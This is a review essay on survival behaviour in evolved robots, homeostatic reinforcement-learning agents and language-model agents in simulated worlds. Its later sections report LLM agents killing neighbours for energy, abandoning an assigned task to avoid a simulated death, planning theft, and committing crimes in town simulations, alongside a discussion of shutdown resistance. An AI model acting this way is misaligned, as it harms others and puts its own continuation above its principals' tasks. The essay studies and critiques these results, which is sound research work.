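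Few tests of predictions about evolved behaviour have been this exact. But the researchers built the choice between keeping and sharing into the network and set the value of each option, so the experiment shows when selection favours sharing. It does not show how sharing might begin among agents without that built-in choice.

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes a related experiment in which robots had to work together to help their group. A robot could push a small token by itself and earn a point for itself alone. Pushing a large token took at least two robots and earned a point for everyone in the group. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots concentrated on the small tokens, while related ones pushed the large tokens even though this lowered their own scores. When the arena contained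 only large tokens, robots evolved to push them together.

Unrelated robots can evolve to avoid helping each other. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* paired robots without memory either with clones of themselves or with random partners. The clones evolved to help each other often. Robots with random partners evolved to forage efficiently, but they helped less than they would have by accident if they had been unable to see their partners.

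### Runs that died out

A population that dies out early leaves few evolved agents to study, so accounts of evolved behaviour come mainly from survivors. Restraint evolved without rewards in Hamon and colleagues' main run, but they also report three collapses and a second survivor that was very different, so their results don't show that evolution without rewards reliably produces restraint. Yaeger's descriptions leave out the failures, so they can show that a behaviour is possible in PolyWorld but not how likely it is. Bejjani and colleagues list the outcome of every run in their main experiments on inland foraging, including the extinctions, which makes their claims about reliability much easier to trust.

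Tuning can introduce a similar bias before the first reported run. If researchers adjust the food supply until populations last, they select a world in which the agents' behaviour happens to allow survival. Waibel and colleagues, for example, chose not to make food worthless to a robot that kept it, because unrelated robots would then have had no pressure to forage and many populations would have gone extinct.

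One remedy is to vary the settings and report where the result no longer holds. When Bejjani and colleagues did this in the 256-cell beach world, inland foraging evolved in at least three of four runs across a roughly thirteenfold range of mutation rates. Agents failed to develop it when mutation rates were much lower, and populations consistently died out without it when rates were much higher. Cutting the rate at which biomass produces energy to about a thirtieth of its normal value did not eliminate inland foraging.

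Extinctions are also evidence that selection favours agents that leave more descendants under present conditions, even if the population uses up what later generations will need or leaves it out of reach. In the beach run that ended at around step 185,000, the population first grew on the rich supply of biomass in the water, then died out less than a tenth of the way through the planned run.

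## Reinforcement learning agents that must keep themselves going

Unlike evolution, reinforcement learning updates a single network as it acts, so one agent can run out of energy thousands of times in training and learn from each attempt.

Designers can build survival into reinforcement learning by rewarding the agent for upkeep or by ending the training episode when its energy store runs out. If the episode ends, the agent loses any reward it would have received later.

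How much an agent loses by starving depends on the discount factor, a number just below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step the agent must wait for it. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns one point per step forever has a total of 100. If it starves after ten steps, its total is 9.6. An agent can therefore learn to eat even though eating earns nothing. When rewards are negative, the effect is reversed. An agent that loses one point per step totals −100 if it lives forever and −9.6 if it starves after ten steps, so it will learn to starve.

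### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed an upkeep objective to explain how animals learn to meet their needs. Each internal variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, has an ideal value called its set point. The agent's drive is its distance from the set points, and its reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls. With one variable and a set point of 100, eating 20 units has these effects:

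| Level before eating | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 110 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

An agent rewarded with one point per unit collected would earn 20 in every row and would never gain by stopping. The homeostatic agent earns the most reward at 90 by eating only 10 units, and at 100 by eating nothing.

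The agent also can't gain reward overall by going hungry in order to enjoy a meal. It loses 20 points when its level falls from 100 to 80 and gains 20 when it eats its way back. The loss comes first, so discounting makes the total negative. Keramati and Gutkin proved more generally that, with discounting, the behaviour that maximises reward also minimises the discounted sum of future drives. Without discounting, only the first and last levels would matter, and an agent could wander dangerously far from its set point in between without reducing its total reward.

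Their full formula covers several needs at once:

drive = (sum over all needs of |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

They chose n greater than m and both greater than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of its distance from the target level, so large shortages count for much more than small ones. If the target is 100, eating 20 units at a level of 60 gives a reward of 1,600 − 400 = 1,200, but at 80 it gives only 400. If the agent at 60 is also 40 units short of water, the same meal gives about 610, so severe thirst makes food less attractive.

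The squared drive also makes the agent avoid risk. At a level of 60, a guaranteed 20 units gives a reward of 1,200, while an even chance of 0 or 40 units gives 800 on average. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to prefer the safer of two places that provided the same amount of food on average.

This caution can be fatal where the energy budget rule favours a gamble. Suppose an agent has 10 units of energy, must use 30 by nightfall and dies if it falls below zero. A steady source of 15 units leaves it at −5, so it always dies. A gamble with an even chance of 0 or 30 units leaves it at −20 or 10, so it survives half the time. The average squared distance from 100 is 11,025 for the steady source and 11,250 for the gamble, so the reward favours the steady source. The formula has no extra penalty for falling below zero, and a designer who wants the agent to gamble must add one.

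A homeostatic agent can still build up a reserve when it can predict a loss. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a cue always preceded a forced drop in body temperature, and the agent learned to warm itself as soon as the cue appeared. The same logic applies to an agent that has 100 units of food, has a set point of 100, and knows it is about to lose 40. If it eats 20 units first, its squared drive is 400 both before and after the loss, compared with 0 before and 1,600 after if it waits. But the designer chose the set point, so an agent that merely keeps its store near 100 has not discovered that reserves are valuable.

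Keramati and Gutkin also asked how an animal could learn to avoid deadly states without visiting them. Their simulated agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down on each trial. Long runs in the wrong direction are unlikely when early choices are random, and each step away from the set point is punished, which makes another less likely. In a million trials, the agent never got more than 40 units from its set point. The simulation had no upkeep, however, so an agent that did nothing was safe.

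A reviewer for eLife objected that people and animals often overeat and take drugs, which does not look like homeostasis. The theory partly explains this by proposing that an animal estimates a food's effect from its taste and can overestimate it. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but has no calories. An artificial agent with a faulty gauge would make a similar mistake. If its target is 100 units and the gauge reads 20 units too low, the agent will keep eating until it reaches 120.

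A sated agent with this reward alone has no reason to resist being switched off, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which would lose future games. The agent earns nothing after an episode ends, but it would also earn nothing if it kept running and its drive never changed. Dying or being switched off is therefore worth the same to it as staying at its current level of hunger forever, which at the set point means staying perfectly fed.

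### Agents with bodies

Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, pointed out that an inactive agent's internal state never changed in the original theory, so the agent needed to reach its set point only once and could then do nothing forever. They rebuilt the theory in continuous time and made internal levels keep changing whatever the agent does, which in effect adds upkeep.

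Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, tested this on an agent in a square room with two hidden resources. The agent's set points for its levels of these resources were 1 and 2. It also had to rest or sleep when it grew too tired. At first it wandered while its resource levels fell below zero. After about 3,000 steps neither level fell below 1 again, and the agent eventually walked almost directly between the two resources.

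The simulation continued even when the agent ran out of energy. The agent learned from the upkeep objective alone, and if running out had been fatal, it would have died before it learned where the food was. The experiment shows that the method can work in one small room with resources that never move, which is a much easier problem than foraging for food that runs out.

The exact form of the reward also matters. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several reward definitions and found that rewarding the change in drive worked best. According to Laurencon and colleagues, a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostasis in that study. Penalizing the agent for its drive at every step is different from rewarding the change, because all its rewards would be zero or negative and dying early could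 give it a higher total.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024), the agent was a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorised joints that had to learn to move as well as to eat. It had two nutrient stores, red and blue. Each store lost 0.00015 units per step and gained 0.1 from a ball of the matching colour. At 20 steps per second, the animal needed one ball of each colour about every 33 seconds to keep its stores level. It died if either store went more than 1 unit above or below the set point, so overeating could also kill it.

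The animal learned to walk to the food it needed, although walking was not directly rewarded. The reward did include small penalties for tilting and for motor effort, so its upright posture was not emergent in the same sense. Movement did not drain either store, so any economy of effort came from the effort penalty, not the risk of starvation.

Yoshida and colleagues then changed how the animal's body used food. When the two nutrients were separate, it chose the colour of food that supplied the nutrient it lacked. When a surplus of one could make up for a shortage of the other, it ate only when it was short of both. Giving one nutrient up to 16 times as much weight in the drive made the animal regulate that nutrient closely and let the other vary more. A designer can therefore change an agent's diet by reweighting its needs, without changing the food supply.

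Habit could also mislead the animals. In tests, every ball contained the same mixture of nutrients, whatever its colour. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that some animals kept collecting blue balls to correct a blue shortage, as they had in training, even when the balls contained mostly red nutrient and the animals already had too much of it. The test results include only animals that survived all 8,000 steps, so they probably understate how much harm such habits can do.

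*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews this research. It describes work by Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own sub-agent and let the sub-agents compete to choose the next action, which seemed to make learning more efficient in complex environments. The review also cites *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis* (Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, 2024) as evidence that a homeostatic reward can motivate a system in the real world as well as in simulation.

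*A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* describes another robot, Mini, whose controller trained in simulation. Mini has artificial versions of needs such as hunger, thirst, boredom and fatigue. Its well-being score started at 50 out of 100 and stayed around 90 during a run of 300 steps. The score could not reach 100 because Mini could attend to only one need at a time while the others got worse.

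### Feeding a partner

Homeostatic agents do not help one another unless helping increases their reward. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) simulated two agents, only one of which could reach food. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The agent with the food could eat it or pass it to its partner. The episode ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

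When its reward depended only on its own energy, the agent with the food rarely passed any, and letting it observe its partner's energy made no difference. It could not survive for long without its partner, but it did not learn to share as a result. Yoshida and Man explain that eating always keeps the agent's own energy high, while passing food risks letting it fall. The end of the episode does not deter the agent because, under a reward for changes in drive, a well-fed agent loses nothing when the episode stops.

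Agents learned to share food when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own. An agent's drive is about 3.0 when its energy is low and about 0.05 when it is high. Feeding a hungry partner therefore lowers the combined drive by about 1.5, while a 10% risk that the agent itself goes hungry raises it by only about 0.3 on average. Agents that could see their partner's energy passed food mainly when it was low, while those that could not see it passed food often, in case the partner was hungry.

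Yoshida and Man got similar results in two environments where agents moved around. They call the sharing emergent, and no one wrote a rule for when to pass food. But the agent's reward depended on its partner's energy, so the sharing is much less surprising than it would have been under a purely selfish reward.

### The quiet corner

Keramati and Gutkin note that drive can also be interpreted as surprise, which is high when an agent is in a state that is improbable for it. In homeostatic learning, a designer decides which states count as normal. In *SMiRL* (surprise-minimising reinforcement learning), by Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), the agent learns this from its own experience. It keeps a statistical model of the states it has seen during an episode, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the next state, so familiar states bring more reward than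 strange ones.

SMiRL agents learned to clear rows in Tetris without any reward for points. In that game, a rising pile of blocks keeps producing unfamiliar boards. In a version of the shooting game Doom, they learned to dodge fireballs. Both games disrupt the agent's situation even if it does nothing, so it has to act to keep that situation predictable.

In a calmer world, the same reward favours finding a dull, safe spot and staying there, which philosophers and neuroscientists call the dark-room problem. Suppose an agent has spent nine of its last ten steps in a quiet corner and one outside. The reward for staying is the logarithm of 0.9, about −0.1, while the reward for going out is the logarithm of 0.1, about −2.3. The reward for going out falls further the longer the agent stays.

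Upkeep partly solves this problem. If the agent can sense its battery, sitting still soon lowers the charge to levels it has never seen, and going to the charger restores familiar ones. But an agent whose battery has been nearly empty for most of its life would come to treat an empty battery as normal. A fixed set point avoids this because it doesn't change with the agent's experience.

Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, propose "mortal agents" whose basic goal is to avoid death by keeping their internal states in range. They expect curiosity to develop because exploring helps an agent stay alive, and suggest that the common practice of rewarding agents for novelty may therefore be unnecessary. They have not yet tested this hypothesis.

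### Survival games

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Hafner designed it to test many abilities in one environment (*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, 2021). An agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters while keeping its health, food, drink and energy above zero (*From Laws to Motivation*, 2024). It can unlock 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond.

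In Crafter, an agent earns one point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 points for each unit of health it recovers or loses. Health has a maximum of 9, so dying directly removes at most 0.9 points, less than one achievement is worth. Death lowers the agent's score mainly by preventing it from unlocking more achievements. Survival is therefore mostly a means to an end, as charging was for Floreano and Mondada's robot.

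Hafner reports that trained agents built tunnels, bridges, houses and plantations. How much of this behavior is emergent is debatable. Placing a stone, planting a sapling and eating a ripe plant are among the 22 rewarded achievements, so agents had a reason to learn these basic steps. But each achievement is rewarded only once per episode, and agents get no reward for arranging stones into a shelter. Building houses is therefore better evidence of emergence than planting a first sapling.

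Scores are hard to compare because researchers use different measures. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Crafter's original score, a kind of geometric mean of the success rates for all 22 achievements. An agent scores 9% if it unlocks half the achievements in every episode and never unlocks the rest, but 50% if it unlocks each achievement in half its episodes. It averages 11 achievements per episode in both cases.

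On this measure, Hafner's human players scored about 50% in 2021, and the best trained agent scored 10%. Later studies often use Craftax-Classic, which *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a faithful remake that runs 250 times as fast. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025), Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues trained an agent on Craftax-Classic that earned more than two thirds of the maximum reward after a million steps, compared with 65% for human players. The 65% and the earlier 50% measure human play differently, so the rise from 10% to two thirds exaggerates the agents' progress.

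Researchers still use the game. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) tests language-model agents on it, measuring the share of achievements they unlock before they die or reach 2,000 actions. Craftax, a larger and harder successor, leaves more room for improvement. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports that Craftax has many goals that none of the methods it compares ever reached.

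Neural MMO, which Suarez, Du and colleagues introduced in 2019, is closer to a pure survival test because agents are rewarded only for staying alive. Up to 128 agents search a shared world for food and water and can attack one another. They learned to forage and explore. Agents trained in larger groups explored more of the map, and did better than agents from smaller groups when the researchers put them together. When the agents belonged to several populations with separate networks, the populations tended to settle in different areas, where they faced less competition.

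The agents received no reward for exploring or for keeping separate territories, so both behaviors count as emergent. Both also make sense for an agent that has to eat, because nearby food soon runs out in a crowd and an agent that wanders further will find more.

### Shared food

Agents can also learn to fight over food even when they can't starve. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to gather apples for one point each. An agent could also fire a beam at its rival, which earned no points, but two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Agents mostly left each other alone when apples grew back quickly, and became more aggressive when apples were scarce.

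The reward explains this pattern. If one apple appears every ten steps and two agents share the apples equally, removing the rival for 50 steps gives the shooter all five apples instead of two and a half. If apples appear faster than either agent can collect them, removing the rival gains nothing and wastes time aiming. The mathematics of ruin also predicts more conflict under scarcity, but these agents had no upkeep and could not die. They fought for more apples, so the result is weak evidence of how agents behave when their survival is at stake.

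In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), agents shared a supply of apples. An apple grew back faster if other apples were nearby, and a patch that agents had stripped completely never recovered. Untrained agents were too clumsy at gathering to do much harm, but as they improved, they destroyed the supply. Later they learned to use the beam to keep others away, so fewer agents gathered at any one time and the apples lasted longer.

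In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, the apple supply survived largely because agents excluded one another. The agents earned a point for every apple, so they had no reason to leave any for others, although some of the foragers that Hamon and colleagues evolved did hold back from eating. Where walls made an area easy to defend, some of Perolat and colleagues' agents kept it for themselves and rewards became more unequal.

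In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem* (Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis, 2024), agents could starve but could not attack. Each started with 100 units of energy, burned 2 per step and could gather up to 5. The shared supply began at 500 units per agent and grew by 0.5% per step. This initially added 2.5 units per agent per step, more than the 2 each agent burned. Below 400 units per agent, growth added less than 2, so the supply shrank even if agents took only what they burned.

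A greedy agent that takes 5 units every step brings the supply below 400 in about 37 steps and exhausts it in about 140. By then it has stored roughly 500 units, enough to survive about 260 more steps. A moderate agent, which gathers only when its energy is below 50, can live indefinitely. The greedy agent could also save the supply if it stopped early enough and lived on its reserves while the food grew back.

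Payne and colleagues gave agents one lifetime to learn moderation. Lone agents without memory usually became greedy and starved, despite having no rivals. With one learning method, 16% survived 1,000 steps because they did not learn the greedy strategy in time. In an earlier study, a lone agent that could learn over many lifetimes became moderate after dying a few times.

Memory helped lone agents. Those whose networks took in the last 25 observations could detect that the supply was shrinking, and many cut back in time. Groups of ten with the same kind of memory did much worse. In one set of runs, they gathered less as the supply fell, but they did so too late, and agents lasted all 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs. Detecting the decline is not enough in a group, because other agents can take the food that one agent leaves.

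The agents seem to have starved partly because their reward encouraged hoarding. Payne and colleagues rewarded each agent with the logarithm of its energy level, which keeps rising, though ever more slowly, as the store grows. An agent with 500 units therefore still gains by gathering more. A homeostatic reward with a set point of 50 would penalise it for doing so, and would push each agent towards the moderate strategy even if the agent had no concern for the others. Payne and colleagues did not test such a reward.

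## Language models in small worlds where running out of energy means death

A language model has learned from a great deal of writing about hunger, death and rivals before it makes its first move, whereas a reinforcement learning agent starts out knowing nothing about food and may starve thousands of times before it learns to eat. Masumori and Ikegami put language models in a version of Sugarscape and concluded in August 2025 that the models show something like a survival instinct.

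### The world and its prompt

The grid has 30 cells on each side. An agent sees a small block of cells around it and can exchange messages with agents slightly further away. Standing still or sending a message uses 1 unit of energy, moving uses 2 and reproducing uses 150. An agent can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. At each step the model receives its energy level, a list of nearby objects and its own notes from the last three steps.

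Masumori and Ikegami used eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI; Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic; and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. The versions they used date from October 2024 to May 2025 and have since been replaced.

The prompt sets no goal, but it contains many hints that the aim is to survive. It mentions killing as a way to get energy. Its status report gives the agent's age in "steps survived" and lists its parent, its descendants and anyone who has attacked it. The agent also has to give its "thoughts and feelings" before it acts. A model trained on thousands of stories and game manuals could infer from these hints that it should stay alive, without having a survival instinct. Masumori and Ikegami tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or simply "attack", and saw similar behaviour. Those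 changes soften the wording, but an agent still gains energy by attacking.

### Foraging, reproduction and sharing

Every model could feed itself when alone with plentiful food. All of them gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt gave positions as coordinates as when it drew a map in text characters. GPT-4.1 did best, with nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. This is poor evidence of an urge to hoard, even though the mathematics of ruin gives little reason to hold such a large store, because the agent had nothing else to do and each move used only one unit more than standing still.

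Masumori and Ikegami studied reproduction only with GPT-4o-mini, because growing populations made the experiment expensive. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps and few agents died. The variance of an agent's energy level at reproduction rose roughly as its average to the power of 1.8, which resembles Taylor's law, a pattern ecologists find in animal populations. The resemblance proves little, because an exponent of 2 would mean only that the standard deviation is a fixed percentage of the average, as it is for many quantities unrelated to life.

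In a third experiment, up to 60 agents lived together for 1,000 steps and could share, attack and reproduce. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to share less when they attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and rarely shared. When food grew in two patches, GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped exploring once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. All the agents faced the same rules and the same threat of death, so these differences must come from the models.

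### Two starving agents

The best-known result comes from a test in which two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stands still dies on the 21st step. If it kills its neighbour at the start, it gains up to 20 units and lives about twice as long. But agents read in the standard prompt that the grid contains energy sources, so the extra time would have looked more useful than it was.

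GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and both Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked. One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. In many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died.

Masumori and Ikegami's results don't fit well with their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest models tested, never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

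The number of trials is also very small. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the spread of the sharing figures also fits six trials per model, so GPT-4o attacked in five trials out of six and each Gemini model in three. A model that attacks 30% of the time has a 12% chance of not attacking in six trials, so even a result of "never" is not firm evidence that a model doesn't attack.

The same caution applies to the effect of telling agents they were players in a simulation game. When told this, GPT-4o attacked in one trial instead of five. If six attacks fell at random among twelve trials, a split at least that uneven would happen 8% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test), so the drop is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold. The evidence from Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker still. In the results table, its attacks fell from three to none, but the accompanying text reports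 the change in the opposite direction.

GPT-4o mostly stopped killing when death was only part of a game, and Masumori and Ikegami take this drop as a sign that its aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct. Their interpretation requires that GPT-4o believed the original scenario was real. The drop is equally consistent with GPT-4o writing a desperate character for a survival story and a more sporting one for a game.

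### The poison zone

In another test, single agents had 20 steps to collect a treasure to the north. In one version the path was safe, and in the other the prompt warned that the agent would have to cross a poison area and would "die soon" if it stepped there.

When the way was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. With poison in the way, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each went from six compliant runs to two. Taken together, that is a fall from 18 runs out of 18 to 6, which chance can hardly explain. GPT-4o-mini also complied only twice, but it had managed only three runs out of six when the way was safe. The results of the two tests, in runs out of six, were:

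| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Shared energy | Complied despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The agents that complied did not reach the treasure and apparently died about halfway there. Agents on the safe route usually advanced 14 cells. On the poisoned route, the three models that always complied advanced 6.7 cells on average, and their runs varied too little for any to have covered all 14. The averages and spreads for the other models also rule out any run of 14 cells on that route. The caption to a picture of the obedient agents' routes nevertheless describes the agents as 100% successful.

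Refusing may therefore have been the sensible choice. An agent that wants only the treasure gains nothing by entering poison that will kill it before it arrives. The agents had to guess from the word "soon" whether they would have time to reach the treasure. A better test would use a slower poison that killed the agent only after it had collected the treasure. An agent that still refused would be giving up the task to save itself.

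### Drive, imitation or reading the rules

Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing, and even suggest that survival pressure could help align AI systems by making cooperation pay. They leave open whether the models form real goals or only match patterns. Three explanations are worth separating, because they predict different things:

- **A drive.** The model favours its own continued existence in any setting. It should then protect itself from poison as well as from hunger, and changing the story should make little difference.
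- **Imitation.** The model continues the kind of story that the prompt resembles. Small changes of wording or setting could then bring out very different characters.
- **Reading the rules.** The model infers that the aim is to keep its energy above zero and plays accordingly, as it would play chess. It should then put survival aside when the prompt supplies another aim.

The table is strong evidence against a general drive for self-preservation. Only GPT-4o protected itself in both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of the trials but walked into the poison every time. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never killed for food, and Haiku gave its energy away while starving.

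GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 kept following a written task until they died, as expected if they took their goal from the prompt. When they had no task, neither attacked, even though attacking was the surest way to live longer. Their training as helpful assistants may have prevented it. The behavior of all eight models therefore need not have a single explanation.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these tests with models from 2026. A useful rerun would include hundreds of trials and compare the word "die" with a neutral description, such as the reversible shutdown in *The Energy Society*, while keeping every number the same.

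### Kinship and "combat rationality"

Moroni and colleagues ran a similar world on a much larger scale, with 135 runs of up to 200 steps. Each run began with 50 agents, all controlled by GPT-4o-mini. Every agent carried a number between −1 and 1, which its children inherited with small changes. The researchers told agents in the prompt that a bigger difference between two agents' numbers made them more inclined to attack each other.

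This instruction had almost no effect. Among agents with a neighbour beside them, the average difference was 0.645 for those that attacked and 0.606 for those that did something else. The difference explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks, so GPT-4o-mini does not simply act out whatever disposition a prompt describes. The sign of a neighbour's number should not have mattered, but agents attacked neighbours with numbers near −1 at about 2.0% of opportunities and those with numbers near +1 at about 1.35%. Moroni and colleagues suspect that the model associates negative numbers with threat, which it would have learned from text.

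More surprisingly, attackers won 58.5% of fights, even though agents cannot see their neighbours' sugar and the prompt does not explain what decides a fight. The agent with more sugar almost always wins and takes the loser's whole store, and the loser dies. The win rate therefore suggests that agents mostly attacked neighbours with less sugar.

Moroni and colleagues called an attack rational if its expected gain was larger than the sugar in the best free cell in view. If that cell holds 3 units of sugar, an agent with 50 units should attack a neighbour with 20, because it will almost certainly gain 20, but the neighbour should not attack, because it would almost certainly die. Agents attacked at 1.41% of the rational opportunities and 1.03% of the others. The researchers call this pattern emergent combat rationality.

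The pattern could arise without agents judging their neighbours' strength, because they know how much sugar they hold themselves. Suppose half the agents hold 50 units and half hold 10, and that rich agents attack at 2% of opportunities and poor agents at 1%, regardless of who is next to them. Two thirds of the attacks between unequal agents would then come from the richer agent.

Food in view could have a similar effect. An attack is more likely to count as rational when the cells an agent can see hold almost no food. Agents also attacked more on poor maps (4% to 5% of decisions) than on rich ones (2% to 3%).

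Attacks were most common among young agents, at 5% to 6% of decisions, and fell to about 2% after 75 steps, by which time most survivors had built up large stores. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, since wealth does not make agents more aggressive in every case. But an agent that wins a fight becomes richer and also keeps a record of the victory in its memory, which may encourage it to attack again. Moroni and colleagues mention learning from past fights as one possible cause.

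The analysis does not test whether agents with equal stores, equal food in view and similar memories still preferred poorer neighbours, which would settle the matter. It puts the probability that chance produced the difference at about 4 in 10²⁷, but that figure treats 376,419 opportunities as independent, although the same two neighbours could stand side by side for many steps.

### Robots that starved beside their food

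In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot, its owner and another person in an isolated town with too little food. GPT-4o controlled both humans by default. The researchers changed the model that controlled the robot and ran each version three times.

Each agent began with 15 units of food and could get more only from the others. It needed three one-unit meals a day and lost a health point for each meal it missed. An agent with 3 health points that ate one meal a day would die on the second day.

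Unlike Masumori and Ikegami's prompt, this one contained a survival goal. It told the robot, "Avoiding death is always your top priority," and pointed out that people could rob or steal. The robots nevertheless died with most of their food uneaten:

| Model controlling the robot | Days survived | Food left, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 12.0 |
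| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.3 | 10.3 |

A sample plan shows how this could happen. The robot scheduled a meeting about meal planning, time to monitor food resources and a review of the day's resource management, but only one meal for itself. Its prompt had described a lifestyle with dinner at around 5 p.m. The robot apparently copied that routine without calculating whether one meal would provide enough energy, even though survival was its stated priority.

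Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek models often hoarded food while OpenAI's showed restraint. The amounts of food left when the robots died do not support this contrast. The robots run by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had almost the same amount left, and DeepSeek-R1's robot had the least. DeepSeek-R1 did commit more ethical violations, about 4.3 per run, but most were spying and none was theft.

Plans to steal appeared in a harsher test, in which the robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and the other person had 100. The researchers examined only the robot's first daily plan. Ten plans by DeepSeek-R1 contained 17 instances of stealing, while DeepSeek-V3's contained none. The lack of food may have made DeepSeek-R1 more likely to plan theft, but adding an ethical instruction removed every violation from its plans.

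### Does scarcity make models attack?

If hunger drives the attacks, they should become more common as upkeep rises. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, tested this with 16 agents controlled by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a nine-by-nine grid. Only upkeep changed from game to game. There were two games at the lowest level and one at each of the others:

| Food used per turn | Attacks | Completed trades | Turns | Survivors |
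|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 and 85 | 11 and 12 | 60 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 61 | 29 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 39 | 16 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

The number of attacks fell as upkeep rose, largely because agents died sooner and had fewer turns to attack. Attacks as a share of all actions fell much less, from about 12% at the lowest upkeep to 9% at the highest. The peak in trade at an upkeep of 5, which Pasichnyk emphasises, comes from a single game.

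These results also show that Claude models sometimes attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked dozens of times per game, though the two Claude models that Masumori and Ikegami tested never did. When Pasichnyk added mating and messages in another game, with upkeep at 2 and a smaller grid, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no attacks. The available options seem to have mattered more than hunger, though one game is weak evidence.

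*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a larger world whose agents run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model. Twenty agents start with 50 units of energy each, live for at most 100 steps and can give energy to one another or take it. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, and hostile acts were rare in all of them. Agents were more aggressive in the version with abundant food than in most of the versions where food was scarce. But the abundant version also gave agents a longer memory, so food may not be the reason.

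How long the populations lasted is better evidence about a supposed survival instinct. With a prompt that gave only the physical rules, they lasted 1,590 steps on average, about as long as with minimal encouragement, so the agents did not need to be told to survive. But when the prompt urged them to be creative, they made many objects, neglected food and rarely reproduced, and the populations died out after about 108 steps, little more than one agent's lifetime. This behavior fits a model that takes its aim from the prompt better than one with a drive to survive, which should not give way so easily to a suggestion about creativity.

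### Towns run by models from 2026

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, came closest to a test with recent models. They ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days, with agents that had to keep up their energy and could also vote on laws, steal and commit arson. The towns differed only in the model behind the agents. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, lists the outcomes for the ten agents in each town:

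| Model | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All survived |
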